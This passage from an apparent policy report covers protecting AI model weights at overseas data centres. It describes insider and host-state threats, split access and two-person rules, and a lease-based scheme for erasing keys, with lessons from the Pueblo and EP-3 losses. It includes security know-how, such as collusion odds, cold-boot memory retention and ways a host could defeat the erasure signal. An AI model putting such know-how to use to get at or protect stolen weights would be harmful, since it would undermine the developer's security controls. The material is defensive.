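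Microsoft also said it had told the government about the escorts, but the security plan ProPublica obtained did not mention any engineers in China or other foreign countries. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work in July 2025. New Pentagon rules that September barred staff from adversarial countries and required escorts to understand the systems they were opening to others. According to ProPublica, logs must now record every command and identify the escort, the person escorted and that person's country.

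An overseas data centre could easily repeat this mistake, because the makers of its servers, switches and cooling controls may all have support engineers in other countries. Its contracts should require every supplier to disclose where those engineers are and to tell the developer before moving the work.

### Access for each job

RAND points out that most people who use a model's weights do not need unrestricted permission to read them. No ordinary job at a site that serves customers requires that permission, although some give a dishonest worker a chance to get around the weights' protection. The table suggests, based on judgement rather than testing, how a developer could divide the work in a partner country with ties to a rival.

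| Job | Access it needs | Who could be local | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer guards | Gates, fences and grounds | Most of the team | No badge for the server halls; no control over inner alarms |
| Inner guards | Doors of the server halls and key room | Nobody | Two on duty; alarms also sound in the developer's home country |
| Electricians | Switch rooms and supply cables; sometimes the halls | Staff for work outside the halls; others only with an escort | One circuit per work order; inspection before the escort leaves |
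| Cooling technicians | Pumps and pipes; sometimes connections at the racks | As for electricians | No laptops or tools of their own in the halls |
| Hardware repairers | The inside of servers | Nobody in halls with valuable models | Two people; one server at a time; photographs before and after |
| System administrators | Commands that affect many machines | Nobody for protected systems | A second person approves each change; no command that exports weights |
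| Remote support engineers | Fault reports and test results | Not applicable, since they work elsewhere | No live connection to protected machines |

Local guards are useful at the outer fence because they speak the language and can deal with visitors and police. The host may also insist that armed guards come from a licensed local company. The inner alarms should report to two places, so that one dishonest or inattentive guard cannot silence them, as a single Marine could have done in Moscow.

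If builders put circuit breakers, valves and pumps in a corridor outside the server halls, local electricians and cooling technicians can do most maintenance without entering the halls. Anyone who escorts them for the remaining work should know their trade, because a guard can see that an electrician has not touched a rack but may not recognise an extra device in a power unit.

Hardware repairers are the greater physical risk because their job is to open machines, and the published attacks on memory slots take only a few minutes of access to a server. System administrators can do more damage without entering the building. They can work from the developer's home country, where the host's police cannot reach them, but the host can still recruit them there, as the Twitter case shows.

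Remote engineers could send their proposed fix to the developer's home country instead of dictating commands to an escort. Qualified staff there would test the fix like any other update. This is slower than a live session, so the developer should have spare machines to carry the load in the meantime.

### What a second person adds

A two-person rule is meant to force a thief to recruit or deceive two people instead of one. It fails if the second person cannot judge the first person's work, as with Microsoft's escorts, or if two dishonest people can arrange to work together, as investigators suspected Lonetree and Bracy had done. Managers should therefore choose the pairs and tell staff who they will work with only shortly before a shift.

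Random pairing delays collusion more than it prevents it. Suppose a site has 100 technicians, two of whom work for the same intelligence service. If managers form new pairs at random each day, the chance that these two work together on a given day is 1 in 99. Over 230 working days, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (98/99)<sup>230</sup> ≈ 90%.

The developer can make repair jobs less useful to a spy by assigning them at random and having a third person inspect the server afterwards. It can also pair people from different employers, so that a spy with influence over one company still has to recruit someone at another.

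Limiting staff access to what each task requires reduces what two dishonest staff members working together can do. A badge could open only one cage, for the hour that a work order allows, and an administrator's permission could expire when the job ends. If nobody can both create and carry out the same work order, a thief also needs help from whoever schedules repairs.

Logs help only if somebody examines them soon enough. A data centre's logs should go immediately to a store in the developer's home country that site staff cannot alter. Reviewers there can compare door records, video, commands and work orders, and ask about any mismatch. When they find one violation, they should search the person's whole history before accepting an explanation. Google could have found Ding's earlier uploads weeks sooner by doing this.

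### Pressure that vetting cannot remove

Vetting can uncover debts, lies, suspicious contacts and past misconduct, but it cannot show what an honest technician will do if a security officer threatens a brother's job or a parent's residence permit. The host can apply such pressure after the developer has finished its checks, even to someone with nothing to hide.

In the UAE the problem goes well beyond citizens, because roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners. Many depend on an employer for their right to live there, and losing that right could mean taking children out of school and leaving within months. A third country can also threaten the relatives of an engineer who works in Abu Dhabi. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that any Chinese citizen or company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security forces.

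American staff are less exposed to pressure from the host than local staff, but the host's police can still arrest a data centre's American engineers, who lack the diplomatic protection from prosecution that an embassy's American technicians have. An engineer who marries a local resident or buys property in the country gives the host new leverage, so vetting has to continue throughout the posting.

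Keeping the decryption keys outside the country protects staff as well as weights, provided the host knows about it. A technician who can truthfully say that a repair needs two people and a key from another country is less useful to a spy. But this does not protect the technician from a recruiter who asks for something smaller, such as plugging in a device or naming colleagues who are in debt.

Staff also need a safe way to report an approach. The developer should promise not to punish anyone who reports promptly, even if the approach began with a forbidden relationship. It should have money and visas ready to move the person and close family out of the country at short notice. The developer may not be able to help parents or siblings who stay behind, so people with close relatives under the host's control should not hold the most sensitive jobs at that site.

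### The case against excluding host nationals

One objection to keeping local people out of sensitive jobs is the cost. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who proposed the escorts to the government, argued that using only American citizens would have made the government's move to the cloud prohibitively expensive. That may have been true of a huge range of software maintained by a worldwide workforce, but far fewer people open servers at one site.

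A site with 100,000 accelerators might replace 14 a day. Suppose there are ten hardware jobs for each replacement, and each job takes two people an hour. That is 280 hours of work a day, or 35 eight-hour shifts, which would require about 60 people, allowing for weekends and leave. At $250,000 each, they would cost $15 million a year, about 0.2 per cent of Epoch AI's $7.6 billion estimate for Stargate UAE's first two buildings. Inner guards, escorts and administrators would add to this, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of the site. Recruitment is a bigger obstacle than cost, as it is for construction monitors.

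Excluding local people may also conflict with the host's employment rules. The UAE has required many private companies with at least 50 employees to raise the Emirati share of their skilled jobs by two percentage points a year, to 10 per cent by the end of 2026. A developer could meet a target like this by hiring Emiratis to work in power, cooling, customer service and the less sensitive halls. If the host also wanted a share of the jobs in the protected halls, the developer would need a written exemption before it chose the site. Without one, it should not run its most valuable models there.

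The unfairness to individuals is harder to answer. Most local engineers would never spy for anyone, and a ban keeps them out of some of the best technical jobs in their own country because of what their government might do. Nationality is also a poor guide to loyalty, since Lonetree and Ames, who spied for the Soviet Union, were both Americans. A ban can deprive the developer of people who would notice that a contractor's story made no sense, and resentment may make those who remain easier to recruit as spies.

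A fairer rule would depend on a person's exposure to pressure instead of their nationality. It would exclude an American with a spouse and children settled in Abu Dhabi from the key room, but allow an Emirati engineer whose close family lived in the United States to apply for sensitive work there. It would still exclude most host nationals from a few jobs at the site, which would harm people who have done nothing wrong. The developer can reduce that harm by keeping the list of restricted jobs short, explaining the reason before anyone applies, and offering equal pay and promotion in the rest of the company.

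## Destroying the weights before a site is lost

Guards, locked cages and vetted engineers protect a site only while the developer controls it. A coup, an invading army or a police raid can end that control within hours, and a missile can end it almost instantly. After that, the weights are safe only if nobody can read what is left in the building.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE. Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from fighting the fires. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

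AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of buildings far enough apart that one accident should not stop them all, but a war can disable several. A second Bahrain zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline, and cruise missiles later struck the Bahrain site, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that most customers had already moved elsewhere, many with the help of backups.

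Less is known about who controlled the buildings afterwards. According to an AWS notice quoted by 404 Media, the first UAE site caught fire at about 4:30 pm local time. The fire department shut off the mains power and the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. In September AWS said only that it had notified "the relevant authorities" and was working with them. There is no public account of who guarded the damaged halls or what happened to the drives, and no evidence that anyone took data from them. But even if the owner cannot put a drive back into service, a laboratory may still be able to read it.

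Iran attacked from a distance and had nobody at the site to collect drives. After a strike like this, the people closest to the equipment are the host's firefighters, police and salvage crews. Bombing therefore threatens the service more than the secrecy of the weights, unless the host or someone in those crews wants the weights. The developer has the original weights at home, so it can erase every copy at the site without losing the model. Its customers may not have copies of their own files, so the developer should encrypt those files with separate keys so that erasing a model doesn't destroy them.

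The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. Brookings warns that such hardening is expensive and may not withstand sustained drone attacks or the loss of outside power. It also warns that no agreement with a host can guarantee a building's physical safety.

### Three emergency destructions that fell short

On 23 January 1968, North Korean forces captured the USS *Pueblo*, a US Navy ship intercepting radio signals off the North Korean coast. The crew spent 20 to 40 minutes destroying classified material before the North Koreans boarded. According to the NSA's *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment*, the order to prepare came fairly early, but the crew did not start destroying material until the North Koreans opened fire.

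Sailors tried to burn papers in two or three rubbish bins in a passageway. They packed others into weighted bags to throw overboard, and used laundry bags and mattress covers when those ran out, but only one bag went into the sea. The North Koreans captured an estimated 50 to 80 per cent of the classified documents. The crew also attacked the radio equipment with fire axes and sledgehammers, but they mostly hit the front panels, which jammed the machines in their racks and left the insides intact. They destroyed only about 5 per cent of the equipment beyond repair.

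The NSA thought the captured cipher machines posed little threat, because nobody could read American messages without the keys. But the ship also carried keys for November and December 1967, which the crew should have destroyed by mid-January at the latest. Anyone who had recorded American messages in those months could use the keys to read them. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the affair describes a worse discovery in 1985, when investigators found that a spy ring in the US Navy, led by John Walker, had been selling secrets to the Soviet Union for 18 years, including keys to coded communications. A captured machine that is harmless without its key becomes a threat if someone sells the key to whoever holds the machine.

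Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979. Some of the staff locked themselves in a vault and shredded papers until the captors threatened to kill a colleague outside unless they opened the door. The shredders cut many of the papers into long strips, which the captors sorted by hand, reportedly with help from carpet weavers, and pieced back together. They published these and other captured files in dozens of volumes. An armed crowd had briefly seized the embassy that February, yet in November the embassy still held files from before the revolution.

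On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft, which made an emergency landing on China's Hainan Island with 24 people aboard. The crew had 29 minutes between the collision and the landing according to the clock times in *10th Anniversary Edition EP 3 Damage Assessment* (EP-3 Cryptologic Assessment Team, 2001), or about 40 according to The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017). They stayed on the aircraft for almost another half hour before handing it over.

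The crew had no shredder, and their only axe was a blunt hatchet about 40 centimetres long. They tore up papers by hand and smashed screens and controls, but left the more sensitive tuners and signal processors intact. One crew member used a metal box of encryption keys as a hammer until it burst open and scattered its contents. Somebody put a laptop containing some of the most sensitive software in the galley, undamaged, because they expected the aircraft to sink. The investigators believe the Chinese copied its drives and then shattered them. The crew tried to break another computer by throwing it to the floor, but when the investigators re-enacted this, the hard drive survived.

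A separate Navy investigation, reported by CBS News, stressed that the crew were probably in shock and had very little time. The assessment team thought the crew had enough time to throw everything sensitive out of the aircraft. Both may be right, because throwing a laptop out of a hatch takes much less time than destroying it with a blunt hatchet.

### Why they ran out of time

Much of what the crews failed to destroy should not have been on board. The *Pueblo* carried four cipher machines for which it had no keys, and the EP-3 carried nearly a month's worth of keys that nobody would need until long after the flight. Neither crew could say exactly what it had destroyed. The *Pueblo*'s crew could not list the keys they had destroyed, so the NSA had to assume that the North Koreans had them all.

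The tools were also too slow for the amount of material, and the people in charge were busy or reluctant to start. The *Pueblo*'s officers waited until the ship came under fire before starting the destruction. The EP-3's mission commander, who was responsible for the destruction, was also struggling to keep the damaged aircraft in the air. Only one member of the EP-3's crew had taken part in an emergency destruction drill in flight, and eight had received no training in emergency destruction. The *Pueblo*'s crew also lacked training. A naval court of inquiry recommended charging the ship's captain with failing to train them, but the Navy secretary dropped the matter.

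Encryption worked much better than destruction in the Hainan case. The military normally changed its keys every day, and within 15 hours of the landing it had replaced all but one of those on the aircraft. The assessment team concluded that designers should treat other secrets the same way, by assuming that equipment will be lost and making its contents useless to whoever finds it.

### A procedure for model weights

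A data centre cannot thin out its files as an embassy can, because every group of accelerators that serves a model needs all the weights. The developer can, however, make nearly every copy unreadable before an emergency begins:

1. Encrypt the weights at home with a key used only for that site, and keep only encrypted copies on the site's disks.
2. Send the key to a machine when it starts, after the checks described earlier, and have the machine erase the key as soon as the model has loaded.
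3. Give the machine a lease, which is a signed permission to keep the weights in memory for a limited time, such as an hour. A server in the home country renews the lease every few minutes.
4. If the lease runs out or a tamper sensor goes off, have the machine overwrite the weights, erase any keys it still holds and switch itself off.
5. If the site is lost, destroy its key in the home country too.
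6. Destroy the drives once staff can do so safely.

The developer loses almost nothing in step 5, because it has the original weights under a different key. The step also prevents any employee from later selling the site's key, as Walker sold the Navy's.

The procedure fails if readable weights ever reach a drive. A server may write part of its memory to a drive when it runs short of memory or saves a crash report. The developer should turn these features off and encrypt each server's whole drive with a temporary key that is lost when the power goes off.

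### Erasing a key compared with wiping a site

Suppose a site has 1,400 racks, each with its own copy of a 1-terabyte model. The speeds and number of drives below are illustrative assumptions.

| Task | Amount of work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Send the order from the American east coast to Abu Dhabi | 11,000 km of optical fibre | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Erase a key | 256 bits | Under a thousandth of a second |
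| Overwrite the accelerators' memory | 288 GB each at 8 TB per second, all at once | 0.04 seconds |
| Overwrite the model's files | 1 TB per rack at 2 GB per second, all at once | 8 minutes |
| Overwrite whole drives | 15 TB each at 2 GB per second, all at once | 2 hours |
| Shred the drives | 14,000 drives, 30 seconds each, five shredders | 23 hours |

In practice the quick tasks would take a few seconds, because each machine has to receive the order, stop the model and confirm that it has finished. The EP-3's crew had many times longer than that.

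Overwriting the files would also have fitted into their 29 minutes, but it is unreliable. A solid-state drive spreads wear by writing new data to fresh cells, so the old data may survive in cells that the computer can no longer address. Overwriting the whole drive is more reliable, though it can still miss cells that the drive has taken out of use. It also takes two hours, during which every machine must have power and respond to commands, and that is hard to guarantee during an attack.

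Encrypted drives are still worth shredding, because someone may find a flaw in the encryption or the key may already have leaked. But shredding can wait until the immediate danger has passed, and staff should never risk their lives to do it. They should start with the drives that held the most valuable model. Drives left in rubble, or in a building that staff cannot re-enter, should count as captured.

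### What remains readable in powered memory

Erasing the key leaves the weights in the accelerators' memory readable. Overwriting them is fast, but some machines will not respond. If a rack has 18 trays, the site has 25,200, and if one tray in a thousand has frozen, about 25 will still hold their part of the model. A thief could combine them. If the model is spread evenly over each rack, every tray holds an eighteenth of it, and 25 trays chosen at random would together contain

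1 − (17/18)<sup>25</sup> ≈ 76%

of the weights on average. The developer should therefore follow the order to overwrite by cutting the power to every rack, using breakers that it controls and that also disconnect the backup batteries.

Memory loses its contents within seconds or minutes of losing power, but cold slows this down. In 2008 researchers at Princeton University showed that memory chips cooled to about −50°C kept more than 99 per cent of their data for ten minutes without power, long enough to move them to another computer and read them there. Doing this with an accelerator's sealed memory would be much harder, but the inner doors should still stay locked for several minutes after the power goes off.

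The fire in March shows why the procedure must not depend on mains power or on a person. If firefighters cut the electricity, each rack needs only a few seconds of battery power to overwrite its memory. When the power comes back, the machines have to wait for a new key.

### Who may give the order

The *Pueblo*'s officers delayed partly because destruction is normally a last resort. Erasing weights does not have to be a last resort, because the developer can load them again. The developer can therefore let one person order an erasure and require two people in the home country to approve a restart after an inspection.

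| Event | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Someone opens a server without a work order | Erase that server | Automatic |
| Contact with the home country fails, with no other alarm | Keep serving until the lease runs out, then erase | Automatic |
| Contact fails and an inner alarm sounds | Erase the whole hall immediately | Automatic |
| Credible warning of an attack | Erase the most valuable models, then evacuate | Site manager or duty officer in the home country |
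| Armed people force their way in | Erase the whole site and refuse all requests for keys | Anyone on the site, or the duty officer |

Nobody at the site should be able to cancel an erasure or restore the weights. In Tehran, threatening a colleague worked because the staff in the vault could open the door. A technician in Abu Dhabi should have no way to comply with such a threat, though captors might not believe this at first. The duty officer should have no other job during an emergency and should not need permission from the landlord, the chief executive or a government department. If American officials want a say in the decision, they should agree on the conditions with the developer in advance.

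The host country may treat the erasure as a crime, especially if a court has already ordered the company to preserve or hand over data. Local staff would have a better defence if the erasure followed automatic rules that the developer had disclosed before any dispute than if one of them decided on it during a raid, but they might still be arrested. Destroying drives also requires the owner's consent. Tom's Hardware, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its part of the Abu Dhabi campus. If so, OpenAI could still insist on a lease clause that lets it erase any machine and shred any drive that has held its weights.

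### The cost of false alarms

Erasing the weights on a false alarm interrupts the service. The first two buildings at Stargate UAE cost an estimated $7.6 billion, or about $4.2 million a day over five years, so shutting both down unnecessarily for six hours wastes roughly $1 million of data centre time. If the theft of a model would cost its developer $1 billion, erasing the weights makes sense whenever it has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a theft.

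This calculation favours destroying the weights early, but it leaves out the harm to customers. A hospital or emergency service might depend on the model, and in a war might need it most on the day the alarm sounds. The developer can switch such customers to a model no better than the best open one, kept on separate machines at the site, or serve them over the network from another country. It should also divide the system so that a fault in one rack does not erase the weights in a whole hall. If faults shut down the whole site every month, managers would soon look for a way to disable the alarms.

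The length of the lease involves a similar compromise. With a one-minute lease, a brief network fault would stop the service, but a one-day lease would give an intruder a day with running machines. An hour seems a reasonable starting point, with a satellite link as a backup for the cables. Tamper alarms should take effect immediately, even if the lease is still running, because the published attacks on memory slots take only minutes.

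A developer can rehearse by erasing real weights, which the *Pueblo*'s crew could hardly do with their files. Every few months it could erase the weights in one hall without warning, sometimes with the network cut or the site manager absent, and then have an independent team try to recover the model from the machines. The team should also look for drives missing from the inventory, and a copy of the inventory should be kept in the home country.

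### A host that blocks or imitates the signal

A host country that wants to prevent erasure might cut the cables and jam the satellite link before its police enter. Under the lease system, this would only start the countdown to erasure, because a machine stops unless it regularly receives permission to continue.

A cleverer host would leave the connection alone so that renewals kept arriving while its technicians worked on a server. It could also force staff to report that all was well. The developer therefore needs tamper sensors that work without the network, and a code word that staff can use to signal that someone is threatening them. Each renewal should contain a new random number, as attestation requests do. The machine should also measure the lease with a timer inside its protected hardware, because an operator could otherwise extend the lease forever by setting the clock back.

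These measures assume that the machine is running the developer's software. Someone who has already defeated the chip's protection can make the machine ignore both the lease and the order to erase. Independent control of the power helps, but a host can usually supply its own electricity. The lease works best on the thousands of machines that an intruder has not yet had time to attack.

### Copies that have already left

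Destroying the weights at a site does not erase copies stolen earlier. A host that had secretly taken a copy might seize the building later, once it no longer needed the developer's goodwill. After losing a site, the developer should review months of records of outgoing data, key requests and repairs, and treat anything it cannot explain as a sign of theft. The Hainan investigators likewise assumed that China would fully exploit everything left on the aircraft.

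The developer must also replace any password, certificate or key that the lost site shared with others. The one key that the American military could not replace within 15 hours of the Hainan landing was a worldwide key for authenticating GPS data. It had 250,000 users, and The Intercept reports that notifying them all took nearly two weeks. If each site has its own keys, losing the Abu Dhabi site requires no changes elsewhere.

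Captured staff can also reveal a lot. North Korea held the *Pueblo*'s crew for 11 months, and the NSA estimated that interrogating the technicians saved North Korean experts three to six months of work on the cipher machines. Engineers at a data centre may know how the model is built, which defences had problems and who in the home country approves the release of keys. If there isn't time both to shred the drives and to get the engineers out of the country, the engineers should come first.
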